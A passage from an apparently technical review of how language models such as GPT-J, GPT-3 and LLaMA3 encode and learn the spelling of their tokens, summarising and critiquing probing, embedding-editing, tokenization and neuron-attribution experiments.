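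Watkins and Bloom asked GPT-J for a typical definition of each altered token to check whether the change had damaged the embedding as a whole, which would make wrong letters poor evidence about where GPT-J stores letters. For the subtraction experiment, they chose 189 whole English words for which GPT-J had switched from the correct first letter to the second letter at some k. In almost all cases, they could raise k well past that point before the definition deteriorated. The table gives four examples.

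| Token | First letter lost at k | Definition still sound at k | A later definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| " hatred" | 2 | 10 | "a person who is not a member of a particular group" (k = 40) |
| " Missile" | 2 | 5 | "to make a sound as of a bird taking flight" (k = 80) |
| "Growing" | 8 | 10 | "to cause to grow" (k = 60) |
| "write" | 14 | 20 | "a small, round, hard, dry, and brittle substance" (k = 40) |

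The margin is large for " hatred" and small for "Growing", whose definition was already circular at k = 20. The selection also favours the method, because the 189 words are those for which the subtraction gave the neatest results.

The addition experiment had similar side effects. GPT-J still defined "bit" as a unit of information when the new first letter was D, W or L. But with V as the new first letter, its definition of "artisan" changed from a person who works with their hands to someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields.

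*Mapping the semantic void*, a follow-up post that Watkins published in December 2023, attributes this loss of meaning to distance from the centroid, the average of all GPT-J's token embeddings, rather than to spelling. Watkins found the same decline when he pushed embeddings in randomly chosen directions. Ordinary tokens lie about 1.0 from the centroid, and none lies further than 1.31. The push of 1.21 in the addition experiment moved embeddings to between 1.5 and 1.7 from it. Outside the normal range, GPT-J draws on a small set of definitions involving members of groups, holes and small round objects.

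A commenter on the post objected that Watkins had ignored layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. This could explain the decline, since moving an embedding far in one direction makes the rest of its content small after rescaling. Watkins doubted this after he found that GPT-J gives the same stock definition, "a person who is a member of a group", when the prompt contains no word. But his finding is consistent with the commenter's explanation, because an embedding whose original content has shrunk to almost nothing gives the model about as little information as a missing word.

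### Does GPT-J use these directions?

The addition experiment is the best evidence that GPT-J's answer responds to the first-letter directions. Subtraction succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, and many kinds of damage to the embedding could cause that. Addition succeeds only if the model gives a letter that the researchers chose beforehand, which would hardly ever happen after a push in a random direction.

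It is less clear how much GPT-J depends on the first-letter directions in ordinary use. A push of 0.61 is probably larger than the component a token normally has along its own letter's direction, because the similarities are so small. A direction can steer the answer when researchers push hard on it and still contribute little otherwise.

*What if This Modified That?* (2021), a study of how models represent sentence structure, proposes a test of whether a model uses the features that a probe reads. If it does, changing those features so that the probe gives a new answer should make the model give the same new answer. GPT-J often fails this test. Reflecting the embeddings changed the rule's prediction for nearly every token but GPT-J's for only about a quarter of them. When GPT-J did change its answer, it usually chose another letter of the token, as the rule often did. This is consistent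 with GPT-J combining these directions with other information.

Other studies have used stricter controls. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) describes pushing a model's internal vectors along a probe's direction to change the results of its calculations. It compares this with pushing in a random direction and with pushing along the vector itself, which leaves the vector's direction unchanged. The best success rate was 0.73, far above the rate for pushing along the vector itself. Watkins and Bloom report what random directions do to definitions but give no such baseline for first letters. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), on whether models can tell cause from effect, tests its probes only on questions held out from training and also trains probes on shuffled labels. Both checks would have helped to separate real letter directions from memorised tokens in GPT-J.

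A definition test can also miss subtle side effects. According to *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), pushing a word's embedding along one feature of meaning, such as soft versus hard, also shifts other features, in proportion to how closely their directions align with the first. A first-letter direction may likewise overlap with directions for grammar or sound, so removing it could change those features even if GPT-J still defined the word correctly.

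GPT-J dates from 2021, and the post has not been peer reviewed, although Watkins and Bloom published their code. The only ability they tested was naming a first letter when asked. They also trained probes for second and third letters, word length and endings such as "-ing", and suggest that a model could spell by combining such directions, but they did not test this. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives some support to the idea that a word's form and meaning are separable. It distinguished the two in Llama-2-7b by using components that copy meaning and components that copy the token itself.

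## How letter knowledge is learned in training

Training adjusts an embedding only when the change improves the model's predictions, and text rarely mentions how to spell the words in it. An embedding can therefore gain information about a token's letters only through something that correlates with those letters and also helps to predict text.

Researchers have run good experiments on two sources of letter knowledge: the grammar and meaning of words, and the places where the tokenizer splits them. Text that spells words out is another obvious candidate, but there is little evidence for it.

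### Grammar and meaning

About 12% of English words contain a "y", but 85% of adverbs do. A model that has learned only that a token is an adverb could predict that it contains a "y" and usually be right.

In their second experiment, Kaushal and Mahowald measured how well this kind of guessing works. They reran their letter-presence probes on grammatical labels instead of embeddings. The labels gave each token's part of speech and, for names, the kind of thing named, such as a person. One set came from spaCy, a widely used language-processing library. Because spaCy expects whole words and many tokens are fragments, they also trained a small network to predict the labels from GPT-J's embeddings and gave the probes its predicted probabilities. The table shows the F1 scores.

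| Input to the probe | All letters | s | y | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from spaCy | 52.3 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 43.8 |
| Labels predicted from GPT-J's embeddings | 61.2 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 53.5 |
| Random vectors | 49.7 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.3 |

The labels help most with letters that mark grammatical categories, such as the "s" of plurals and the "y" of adverbs, and are nearly useless for "q". GPT-J's full embeddings scored at least 83 on every letter, so grammar can explain only a small part of the letter information they contain. The 61.2 score may even overstate grammar's contribution, because the network computed the label probabilities from GPT-J's embeddings, and those probabilities may carry some letter information unrelated to grammar.

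Meaning could contribute too. Many English words that begin with "sl" relate to sliding (slip, slide, slope), and many that begin with "gr" relate to grasping (grab, grip). In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano tested grammar and meaning together by training a small GPT-type model on altered web text. They replaced each vocabulary entry with a random string, the same one every time, so that "she dreams she is dreaming" became "wij gkaswd wij dj qwdmfans". This keeps the sentence structure but removes any connection between a word's letters and its use. On the length-matched test of letter presence, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 53.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

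They also trained versions in which every whole word was one token. These models never receive a word in pieces, so they can't learn about its letters from how the tokenizer splits it. Accuracy was still 61.2% on normal text, but 50.0% on the replaced text. This is the clearest evidence that the way people use words carries information about their letters.

Sato and Sasano had less success in separating meaning from grammar. To test the role of meaning, they put all tokens with the same letter before the probed one in either the training data or the test data. A probe for "l" then couldn't learn from one "sl" word and apply that to another. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.3%, which they attribute to associations like those among "sl" words. But the split also separates tokens with the same grammatical ending, so grammar may account for some of the drop.

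One experiment tested the effect of grammar by stripping endings such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text, which gave 58.2%. Also removing endings like "-ly" and "-tion" gave 57.3%. The paper compares these figures with the whole-word model's 61.2%, but describes the stripped models as using a subword tokenizer. If they do, the figures should be compared with 66.7%, and the effect of grammar is more than twice as large as reported.

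### Where the tokenizer cuts

GPT's tokenizer turns "dictionary", its plural, the same forms with a space in front and one misspelling into eight different tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald argue that a model benefits from connecting these tokens, because they all stand for the same word. The model could learn each connection separately, but knowing the spelling of every token would cover all of them, including ways of splitting a word that never occurred in training. Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a word of eight or more letters occurs in over 200 different tokenizations in a sixth of the Pile, a large open collection of text, and many of these have no token in common.

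If models learn letters this way, splitting words in more varied ways should teach them more. Kaushal and Mahowald tested this with CBOW, an older method that learns one fixed vector for each token by predicting tokens from their neighbours. They trained models on 1.1 billion characters of the Pile and, with a set probability, replaced a word's normal split with a random alternative that used tokens from the same vocabulary. For example, GPT-J's tokenizer splits "schematics" into "sche", "mat" and "ics", and the alternative might be "schema" and "tics".

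| Tokenization | F1 of the letter probes |
|---|---|
| Whole words | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 63.2 |
| 5% of words re-cut | 66.0 |
| 10% re-cut | 65.6 |
| 20% re-cut | 64.2 |
| 50% re-cut | 62.3 |

The gain at 5% is small, but it was consistent across random seeds and data splits. Kaushal and Mahowald suspect that the later fall comes from the small training text, since heavy re-cutting leaves fewer occurrences of each token to learn from. The experiment makes the idea plausible for large models but doesn't test it on one, because CBOW has no transformer layers.

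Sato and Sasano found that a model can also learn about letters when the tokenizer always cuts the same string in the same way. Byte pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order of priority. Suppose it is given the string "␣abcd" and merges the space with "a" first. If the pair "bc" ranks above "cd", the result is "␣a" and "bcd". If "cd" ranks above "bc", the result is "␣ab" and "cd". Where a cut falls therefore depends on the letters on both sides of it, and some tokens can follow each other only if their letters allow it. A model indirectly learns something about tokens' letters when it learns which tokens tend to be neighbours.

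To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano replaced every letter of the training text with a random one, so there was no language to learn from. A whole-word model scored 50.0% on letter presence, while a model with byte pair encoding scored 58.2%. They then built a tokenizer by hand, with every string of one to three lower-case letters in its vocabulary and their own merge rules, and the model that used it scored 62.4%. When they replaced each token in that model's training data with a random token of the same length, accuracy fell to 50.1%, so only the merge rules could have caused the difference.

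Spelling rules are another source of letter knowledge. In English, "ck" hardly ever begins a word, so a token that ends in "c" limits what can come next. Sato and Sasano cut ordinary words into groups of three letters ("enterprise" becomes "ent", "erp", "ris", "e") so that the cuts no longer depended on merge rules. The probes were right 80.3% of the time for tokens inside a word, but only 50.1% of the time for tokens at the start of a word, which is no better than guessing.

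That second figure is strange, because grammar and meaning should have helped with the beginnings of words, as they did for the whole-word models, and the tokens at the start of a word include every short word in full. The effects of the several sources evidently don't simply add together. The model was also small, and Sato and Sasano leave open which cues matter in larger ones.

### Text that spells words out

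Web text contains alphabetical lists, words with spaces between the letters ("t h e"), typos and rhymes, and a model could learn about spelling from any of these. How much it learns from them is mostly conjecture.

Kaushal and Mahowald looked for signs that GPT-J had learned letters from alphabetical lists or from words written with spaces between the letters. If alphabetical lists were the main source, the probes should have been much better at first letters than at second letters, but the gap was less than a point. If spaced-out words were the main source, common words should have been easiest, because they are more likely to be written that way, but they weren't easier.

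Neither check is strong. An alphabetical list also groups words by their second and third letters, so it could teach those letters too. And people may spell out rare and difficult words more often than common ones.

Typing errors fit the argument about splitting words in varied ways, since "dicionary" appears in the same contexts as " dictionary" but as different tokens. The CBOW experiment didn't test this, though, because it split words into tokens differently without changing their spelling. Rhymes would link tokens by sound, which is an unreliable guide to English spelling ("blue" rhymes with "through"). A later section covers models' features for sounds.

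A direct test would be to remove such text from a training corpus and train a model on the rest. Neither study did this, and Sato and Sasano name word lists and spelling rules among the sources they could not exclude.

### The "spelling miracle"

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering*, Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) investigated why image generators misspell words on signs and posters. They suspected the text encoder, the language model that turns the user's prompt into vectors, because it receives tokens rather than letters. Their test, WikiSpell, gives a model a word from Wiktionary and asks for its letters separated by spaces. They grouped the words by frequency and kept the test words out of the training set.

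They fine-tuned several sizes of Google's T5 model on such examples. They gave PaLM, a much larger Google model, only 20 examples in its prompt. For comparison, they also fine-tuned ByT5, a relative of T5 that reads text as bytes and so receives every letter. The table gives the percentage of English words spelled correctly.

| Model | Parameters | Most common 1% of words | Least common half |
|---|---|---|---|
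| T5 Base | 250 million | 36 | 75 |
| T5 XXL | 11 billion | 68 | 90 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 84 | 69 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 99 | 97 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 100 | 99 |
| ByT5 Base | 300 million | 99 | 100 |

Liu and colleagues called the largest models' near-perfect spelling the "spelling miracle" to stress how hard it is to work out a token's spelling only from where it occurs. Accuracy was lower outside English, with the largest PaLM model spelling 89% of Arabic words and 63% of Thai words correctly.

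They conclude that models without letters as input need more than 100 billion parameters to spell this well. Their own results already make that doubtful, since PaLM with 62 billion parameters was close behind. LLaMA3-8B's score of 94% on Hiraoka and Inui's tokens is stronger evidence against it. The two tests used different words, but the gap between 8 billion and 100 billion parameters is large enough to suggest that parameter count was a proxy for something else, probably the amount or kind of training text. T5 and PaLM differ in training text and architecture as well as size, and the smallest PaLM beat a larger T5 on common words.

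The most common words were the hardest for T5. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, which stores 87% of them as single tokens. Their fine-tuning results support this explanation. When they trained all of T5 XXL's parameters instead of keeping the encoder frozen, accuracy rose from 65% to 90% on the least common words, but only from 66% to 68% on the most common. A rare word consists of several tokens that also occur in other training words, so the model can memorise how to spell each piece. A common test word that is a single token never appears in the training set, by design. Fine-tuning therefore taught T5 to spell particular tokens, but hardly any general way to spell new ones.

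### Sudden or gradual

In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) asked when in training a model becomes able to work with letters. They made up the vocabulary to avoid any influence from real language. Each multi-letter token is a random string of 4, 6 or 8 letters, and a vocabulary has between 256 and 32,768 entries. A sentence is 16 of these tokens in random order.

Their 10-million-parameter model learned 19 tasks at once. Seven tasks, such as reversing the word order, require working only with whole words. The other twelve, such as removing every "r" or writing the sentence backwards, require working with letters. In the letter tasks, the same string may appear as one token in the question and as separate letters in the answer, or the other way round. The model can learn which letters a token contains only from these pairings.

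Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. The rise came later with larger vocabularies and longer tokens. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, the model had not started to improve when training ended at 750,000 steps. Widening the model to 45 million parameters brought the rise at step 180,000, and widening it to 150 million brought it at step 81,000.

Cosma and colleagues explain the abruptness with percolation theory, which describes how a network suddenly becomes connected as it gains links. In their account, each link is a token-letter pair the model has learned, and the skill appears once there are enough links. When they rescaled the training steps by a factor calculated from vocabulary size and token length, the learning curves for different vocabularies coincided.

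Sato and Sasano, by contrast, probed their model at five points in training and found a steady rise from 61.4% to 66.7%. The difference may come from the scoring. Cosma and colleagues count an answer only if it is entirely correct, so small errors per letter add up, as they do in SpellingBee's whole-token scores. Writing 16 four-letter words backwards takes 64 correct letters, which a model with 90% accuracy per letter manages about once in 850 attempts and one with 99% accuracy manages more than half the time. A gradual gain in letter knowledge can therefore look like a sudden new skill. Cosma and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching affects the curves, but point to earlier work in which less strict measures shifted at the same point in training.

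They also argue that ordinary text gives a model almost no help with spelling, since people don't mention the letters of the words they write. They express this as the mutual information between a context X and the spelling C of the word that appears in it:

I(X; C) = E[ log( p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ) ]

In the synthetic sentences, context gives no information about a token's spelling, because the strings and their order are random. In real text it gives some, since Sato and Sasano's whole-word model could learn only from context and still scored 61.2%. The synthetic experiment therefore measures how slowly a model learns letters when it must learn each token's spelling from explicit examples. Real models get more clues, but they also train on harder material. The same small model never learned the letter tasks on Wikipedia sentences with the tokenizers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2.

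### Adding the spelling to the input

If models fail at letter tasks because they lack information about letters, giving them that information should help. Itzhak and Levy started RoBERTa from embeddings that encoded spelling and saw no lasting benefit for predicting hidden words, but training could overwrite those embeddings.

Rabe and colleagues made the spelling a permanent part of the input. For a token t with bytes b_1 to b_16 (they cut longer tokens and pad shorter ones), their spelling bee embedding is

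e_chars(t) = (1/α) Σ R_i e(b_i)

e_bee(t) = ½ (e_tok(t) + e_chars(t))

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding and e(b_i) is one of 256 learned byte vectors. R_i rotates the byte vector by an amount that depends on its position i, so "tea" and "eat" get different sums. The constant α keeps the two parts at about the same length. The change adds almost no computation to training.

The researchers compared spelling bee models of several sizes, from about 44 million to about 800 million parameters, with ordinary transformers trained on the same data in the same order. They tuned the baselines with over 1,500 training runs, which matters because a badly tuned baseline is a common reason for apparent gains. The spelling bee models had a slightly lower test loss (the error in predicting held-out text) at every size. The researchers estimated that an ordinary model would need about 8% more compute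 to match a spelling bee model.

The largest spelling bee model also named the letter at a given position 16.2% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary model. It scored higher on 16 of 19 general benchmarks, but many of these differences are tiny, and models this small are close to guessing on some of the tests. The biggest gain, from 13.1% to 29.8% on a Korean exam with four options per question, is due in large part to the ordinary model scoring below the 25% expected by chance.

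Rabe and colleagues trained several variants of the largest model to find out whether the gain in test loss comes from spelling.

| Variant | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 |
| Without the rotation, so letter order is lost | 2.899 |
| Each token gets the spelling of a random other token | 2.901 |
| First character only | 2.907 |
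| One extra vector, the same for all tokens | 2.912 |
| Spelling only, no ordinary embedding | 2.915 |

Wrong spellings kept about three quarters of the gain and did better than the correct first letter alone. Correct spellings lowered the loss by about 0.004 more than wrong ones, so most of the improvement in predicting text has little to do with knowing how words are spelled. It may come from sharing byte vectors among many tokens, although the variant with one vector for all tokens rules out the simplest version of that explanation. Rabe and colleagues did not report letter tasks for the variants, so the larger improvement in counting may still depend on correct spellings.

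Cosma and colleagues added a one-layer transformer, with one million parameters, that reads the letters of each token, and let every layer of the main model attend to its output. With 8,192 four-letter tokens, the model began to succeed at letter tasks after 77,000 steps, while a plain model of the same size never did. A plain model needed 15 times the original size to begin succeeding at about the same step. Access to the letters also helped on the Wikipedia sentences.

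### Splitting tokens at random

*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea of varied cuts to transformers, leaving the vocabulary and the model unchanged. After the normal tokenizer has run, the method picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens that make up the same text, so that "example" might become "exam" and "ple". It does this about once for every ten tokens, and it can split the resulting pieces again.

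They trained a model of 50 million parameters on randomly split tokens, and others with normal tokenization and with BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips merges. They then fine-tuned all the models, using normal tokenization, on the same multiple-choice questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most n's or which is the shortest. The model trained on random splits soon reached near-perfect accuracy. The one trained with normal tokenization never reached high accuracy, and the one trained with BPE-dropout scored between the two.

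The model trained on random splits also did better on a separate benchmark of letter and word manipulation, and it matched the others on ordinary language tests. To check for memorised answers, Sims and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on questions about substrings up to half as long as the answer, then tested them on longer substrings. The model trained on random splits answered these questions almost perfectly, while the normal model did noticeably worse on them than on the shorter ones.

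Random splits also work late in training. After 30,000 steps of normal training, 2,000 more steps with random splits produced near-perfect results on the letter questions, but 2,000 more steps with normal tokens did not. GPT-2 improved in the same way after 7,000 extra steps. These results make it unlikely that the models merely needed more training.

### Fine-tuning on strings

A remedy that takes less compute is to train an existing model directly on the tasks it fails. *StringLLM* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on string processing raised average accuracy over three kinds of string by 39 points for Gemma-2-9b, 43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 57 for Mistral-7B. Accuracy before fine-tuning was lowest on random strings, where it rose from 14% to 74% for Mistral. The models' average scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points.

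These gains are large, but they are weak evidence of what the models know about their tokens. The scores come from a prompt that asks the model to write a program, which then processes the string. A model could improve by writing better programs, even if it can't spell.

### Is missing spelling the cause?

Adding letters improved performance on letter tasks wherever researchers tested it, so a lack of spelling information is part of the reason models fail at them, but not all of it. Rabe and colleagues gave their models the letters but no special practice beyond three worked examples in the prompt, and even with spelling bee embeddings the best model still miscounted letters nearly three times in four. Cosma and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models on the letter tasks throughout, and the models that received letters as input learned the tasks early.

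Sims and colleagues make the fairest comparison, because they gave all of their models identical practice on the letter questions. Only the model with random splits benefited fully from that practice, because it could learn from the splits which characters its tokens contain. Spelling knowledge and practice both seem necessary, at least in models this small.

Extra spelling knowledge does very little to help a model predict ordinary text, and models apparently learn only as much as helps with that task. Arithmetic is an exception, because individual digits matter in a way that individual letters rarely do. GPT-4o's tokenizer gives "2", "20", "200" and "201" four unrelated IDs. When Sims and colleagues trained models to add long numbers, those with normal tokenization improved slowly, as if learning one sum at a time. The model trained on numbers split into tokens at random soon reached near-perfect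 accuracy, even on questions tokenized in a way it had not seen in training.

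## Spelling a token out, layer by layer

Many language models can write out most of their tokens letter by letter. Watkins found that GPT-3 spelled about 85% of tokens correctly when the prompt included one worked example, which spelled " table" as T-A-B-L-E. In one batch of 500 random tokens, GPT-3 got 420 right.

Hiraoka and Inui used three examples, "hello", "world" and "orange", each followed by its letters with spaces between them. LLaMA3-8B scored 94.4% and Amber scored 58.9%. Hiraoka and Inui tested only single tokens, because when a word is split into "token" and "s", the second token is the word's last letter. They also left out smaller models, because models of about three billion parameters had spelled too poorly in early trials.

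Longer texts are much harder for small models. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked models to turn a text into a log of keystrokes, one character at a time. GPT-5 wrote 99% of the logs without error and GPT-4 wrote 90%, but Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrote only 2%. A single wrong character makes the whole log count as wrong, and the model must also follow an unusual format, so the 2% doesn't mean that the model can't spell.

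The models in Hiraoka and Inui's test were less accurate on later letters, but the drop must be small for LLaMA3-8B. It spelled 94.4% of tokens without error, so it got at least that share of fifth letters right.

Hiraoka and Inui found that spelling accuracy was roughly level for tokens from five to fourteen letters long. If Amber had the same independent chance of error on every letter, its 58.9% accuracy would correspond to about 93% per letter on seven-letter tokens, and it would spell 68% of five-letter tokens correctly but only 35% of fourteen-letter ones. One likely reason accuracy didn't drop this way is that the end of a long word is easy to guess from its beginning.

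### A tree of next letters

A model writes a spelling one letter at a time, and each letter becomes part of the input for the next. Watkins therefore describes a spelling as a tree of probabilities rather than a sequence of letters. Each point in the tree has up to 27 branches, one for each letter and one for stopping. As in SpellingBee's formula, the probability of a complete spelling is the product of the probabilities along its path, but here the product also includes the probability of stopping. Each probability depends on the prompt, which contains the token to be spelled, and on the letters already written.

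Watkins's program SpellGPT draws these trees. It follows up to five branches from each point and drops a branch when its total probability falls below 0.01. Watkins and Bloom show a tree for " Hyundai", which GPT-3 misspelled as H-Y-D-I-A-N-A in Watkins's test. After the correct H and Y, GPT-3 skipped the U and the N and wrote D, which ruled out the correct spelling. The letters from D onward spell a familiar name, Diana.

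In that test, GPT-3 always wrote its most probable next letter, which doesn't always lead to the most probable spelling. Suppose that after H-Y it gave D a probability of 0.45 and U a probability of 0.40. If the letters after U were almost certain and the probability after D were spread over many spellings, HYUNDAI would be the most probable spelling overall, but GPT-3 would still write D.

### What GPT-3 gets wrong

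Watkins sorted GPT-3's misspellings by type, and the table gives some of them. His program cut each answer off at the length of the token, so "DISCIPL" is a truncated "DISCIPLE".

| Token | GPT-3's spelling | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| " justifying" | JUISING | right beginning and end, wrong middle |
| " activation" | ACTION | letters missing |
| " align" | ALINE | right sound |
| " diabetes" | DIABETIS | right sound |
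| " despise" | DISCIPL | turned into another word |
| " redundancy" | REDUCATION | turned into something like another word |
| "pected" | EXPECT | spelled a longer word that contains the token |

Errors in the middle of a token fit Hiraoka and Okazaki's results, since their probes also did best on the first and last three letters. "DISCIPL" seems to come from the tree, because "disciple" is a likely way to continue after D-I-S-C even when the token is " despise".

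The phonetic errors are the strangest, because GPT-3 trained only on text. Watkins calls them a mystery. A commenter on his post suggested that models learn spelling partly from people's misspellings, which are often phonetic, and from the corrections that follow them. That would explain why GPT-3's mistakes look human, though Watkins didn't test the idea.

The example in the prompt can also affect how GPT-3 spells a token. After the T-A-B-L-E example, GPT-3 spelled " Taliban" as T-A-B-L-A-N-I. It spelled the token correctly when Watkins used "wings" or "crush" as the example. So GPT-3's next letter depends on both the token and the letters already in its input.

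### Reading the next letter at each layer

Hiraoka and Inui next looked for the layer at which a model has worked out the letter it is about to write. They used the same type of probe as in their embedding test, but gave the probe for letter N the residual stream at the position just before that letter. For the third letter of " token", the prompt ends with "token: t o", the probe receives the vector at "o", and the right answer is "k". They repeated this for the first five letters at every layer.

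In LLaMA3, Gemma and Qwen, probes on early layers predicted the next letter fairly often, probes on middle layers did worse, and probes on late layers were almost always right. In Amber, probe accuracy had no early peak and rose less in later layers. At the last layer, the probes were about as accurate as the models' own spelling.

The late rise is steep, and Hiraoka and Inui call the layer where it happens the breakthrough. They find it by averaging the gain in accuracy from each layer to the next over the second and later letters, then picking the layer with the largest gain. In LLaMA3-8B it comes about 45% of the way from the embedding to the final layer, around layer 14 of 32. In Gemma it comes later. Accuracy keeps improving after the breakthrough, particularly in the last two layers.

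When Hiraoka and Inui separated the letters with slashes instead of spaces, the breakthrough came at about the same layer, and the late rise was easier to see.

They conclude that the model recognizes in its middle layers that the task is spelling, and behaves more like a language model for characters in its last layers. The probe results fit this account, but they only show when the next letter becomes readable. The vector in the last layers is about to become the model's prediction, so a probe there should succeed whenever the model is about to write the right letter, even if the model looked the letter up much earlier at another position.

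In LLaMA3 and Gemma, accuracy also fell sharply between the embedding and the first layer. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the first layer may disrupt the letter information. A simpler explanation is that the probes read different positions at the two depths. Before the first layer, the vector at "o" is just the embedding of "o", which is the same whichever token is being spelled. For the first letter, the probe would read the colon, which is the same in every prompt. If the probes score well at depth 0, they are probably reading the embedding of " token". The accuracy after the first layer then comes from a different position, where a single layer of attention has had little chance to bring in information about " token".

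### Which neurons matter

Hiraoka and Inui's second analysis looks for individual neurons that help the model choose the right letter. A neuron here is one of the numbers that the non-linear function in an MLP produces. They scored each neuron w for its contribution to the correct letter c after a prompt x:

Attr(w | c, x) = (w̄ / m) × Σ ∂P(c | x, w = (k/m) w̄) / ∂w, summed over k = 1 to m

Here w̄ is the neuron's actual value on the prompt and m is 20. The method sets the neuron to 1/20 of w̄, then 2/20, and so on up to w̄, while the rest of the computation runs as usual. At each step it measures how steeply the probability of the correct letter changes with the neuron's value. The neuron's score is the average slope times w̄, which approximates how much the neuron adds to that probability. If setting a neuron to zero would lower the probability of "k" from 0.76 to 0.70, its score would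 be about 0.06.

All neurons were ranked by score for each of 1,000 tokens at each letter position. A neuron counted as a "knowledge neuron" for a position if it ranked in the top 1% for at least 75% of the tokens.

These neurons cluster in the middle layers and near the end. Most of those for the first letter are in the middle, and most of those for later letters are near the end. The middle cluster is roughly where the breakthrough happens, about halfway through the layers in LLaMA3 and later in Gemma. The first letter has the most neurons of its own, and the number falls until the third letter and then stays small. Hiraoka and Inui infer that the models use general mechanisms to start spelling a token and neurons more specific to that token for later letters.

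The 75% rule excludes neurons that help spell only a few tokens. A neuron that helps write the "k" in " token" and a few similar words can't reach the top 1% for 750 of 1,000 tokens, however important it is for those words. The rule selects neurons that help with most tokens, such as those that favour single letters as output or keep track of the place in the word. These neurons may be essential to spelling without containing any information about how a particular token is spelled. If later letters depend on token-specific neurons, as Hiraoka and Inui infer, most of those neurons are missing from their lists.

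They also tried grouping by the letter the model writes instead of its position. The neurons for particular letters were mostly close to the final layer, as one would expect of neurons that turn a decision already made into an output. Their location doesn't show that they do this, though.

To test whether the selected neurons matter, Hiraoka and Inui switched off the 100 most influential ones for each letter position in LLaMA3-8B. Accuracy fell only a little for the first two letters and much more from the third letter on. This is their only spelling experiment that changes the model's computation, so it is better evidence of a causal role than the probes. But they report no comparison with switching off 100 random neurons, so some of the drop could come from removing any 100 neurons. The experiment also doesn't show whether the neurons supply the letter or help to guess it from the letters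 before. Hiraoka and Inui describe the neurons for later letters as responsible for predicting characters from context.

### Attention to the token

The input contains " token" only as a single token, so the positions that write its letters must get information about them from that token's position through attention. Hiraoka and Inui therefore measured how strongly each layer attends to the token being spelled. For 1,000 tokens that the model spells correctly, they averaged the attention weight on the token from the token itself, the colon and each written letter, then averaged over all heads in the layer.

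They first removed the attention weight on a marker at the start of the text and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, because models tend to put a lot of attention on that marker. If a head gives the marker 0.6 and " token" 0.1, the corrected weight on " token" is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

In three of the four models, attention to the token peaked at the breakthrough layer. This suggests that the jump in probe accuracy happens when the model retrieves the token's letters through attention. Amber was again the exception, with lower attention to the token overall. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that it has to rely on the wider context because its embeddings contain so little information about letters.

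Three matches out of four suggest that the attention causes the breakthrough, but they don't establish it. A layer's average could hide one head that is responsible while the others attend elsewhere. Attention weights also don't show what a head copies. A head with a weight of 0.9 on " token" could be copying its meaning, or the fact that it is a noun. Switching off attention from the written letters to " token", one layer at a time, would test the causal claim directly.

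### From "t o" to "k"

Put together, these results suggest the following account of how LLaMA3-8B spells " token" once it has written "t o".

1. At the start, the vector at "o" contains only the embedding of "o". It has no information about " token" or about the "t".
2. In the early layers, attention brings in some information from earlier positions. A probe can name "k" as the next letter some of the time.
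3. In the layers before the middle, the probes do worse. Hiraoka and Inui think the model is working out what the prompt asks for, since it has to recognise from three examples that it should be spelling.
4. At a depth of about 0.45, attention to " token" peaks and the probes for the later letters improve abruptly.
5. In the last layers, neurons near the output help to raise the probability of "k", and the model writes it.
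6. "k" joins the input, and the same process at its position should produce "e".

The model must also track how much of the token it has spelled. When spelling " cocoon", it should write C after C-O but O after C-O-C-O, even though both sequences end in the same two letters. Hiraoka and Inui's results don't identify which part of the model tracks this.

Steps 2 to 5 are based on averages over many tokens, and nobody has traced them for " token" itself. It is also uncertain how much step 4 relies on knowledge of the token and how much on guessing from "t o".

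### Knowing the token or guessing the next letter

When the probe reads the vector at "o", the model has already written "t" and "o", and attention can bring both into that vector. A probe could therefore predict the next letter well by learning which letters tend to follow others. This wouldn't help much with predicting K after T-O, but it would make N an obvious guess after T-O-K-E.

Hiraoka and Inui split the data at random, so "liberty" can be in the training data and "libert" in the test data, which makes guessing easier. A probe that can read L-I-B-E-R from the vector might have learned to answer T without any information from the token being spelled. Hiraoka and Inui also defined the breakthrough using only the second and later letters, for which the model has already written at least one letter.

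This is more than a theoretical worry, because accuracy stays level on long tokens and GPT-3 can write new sentences in the spelling format. When Watkins asked it to spell " Nixon" but started the answer with I-R-E-P-R-E-S-E-N-T-, GPT-3 continued letter by letter with a rambling sentence about power and the end of the world. Watkins chose among its likely continuations, so the sentence is partly his, but it still shows that GPT-3 can predict the next letter from the previous ones when it isn't spelling the token.

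Hiraoka and Inui's probes read a position where the earlier letters are given, so they need a baseline that is given the same letters. Itzhak and Levy's random-vector control comes close to this, because SpellingBee could use the letters it had already written. SpellingBee spelled nothing correctly in that control, but it had to get every letter right, including the first.

A method by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, provides one. It trains one probe on a baseline B and a vector h together, and another on B alone, with zeros in place of h. The difference in performance is what h adds:

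gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

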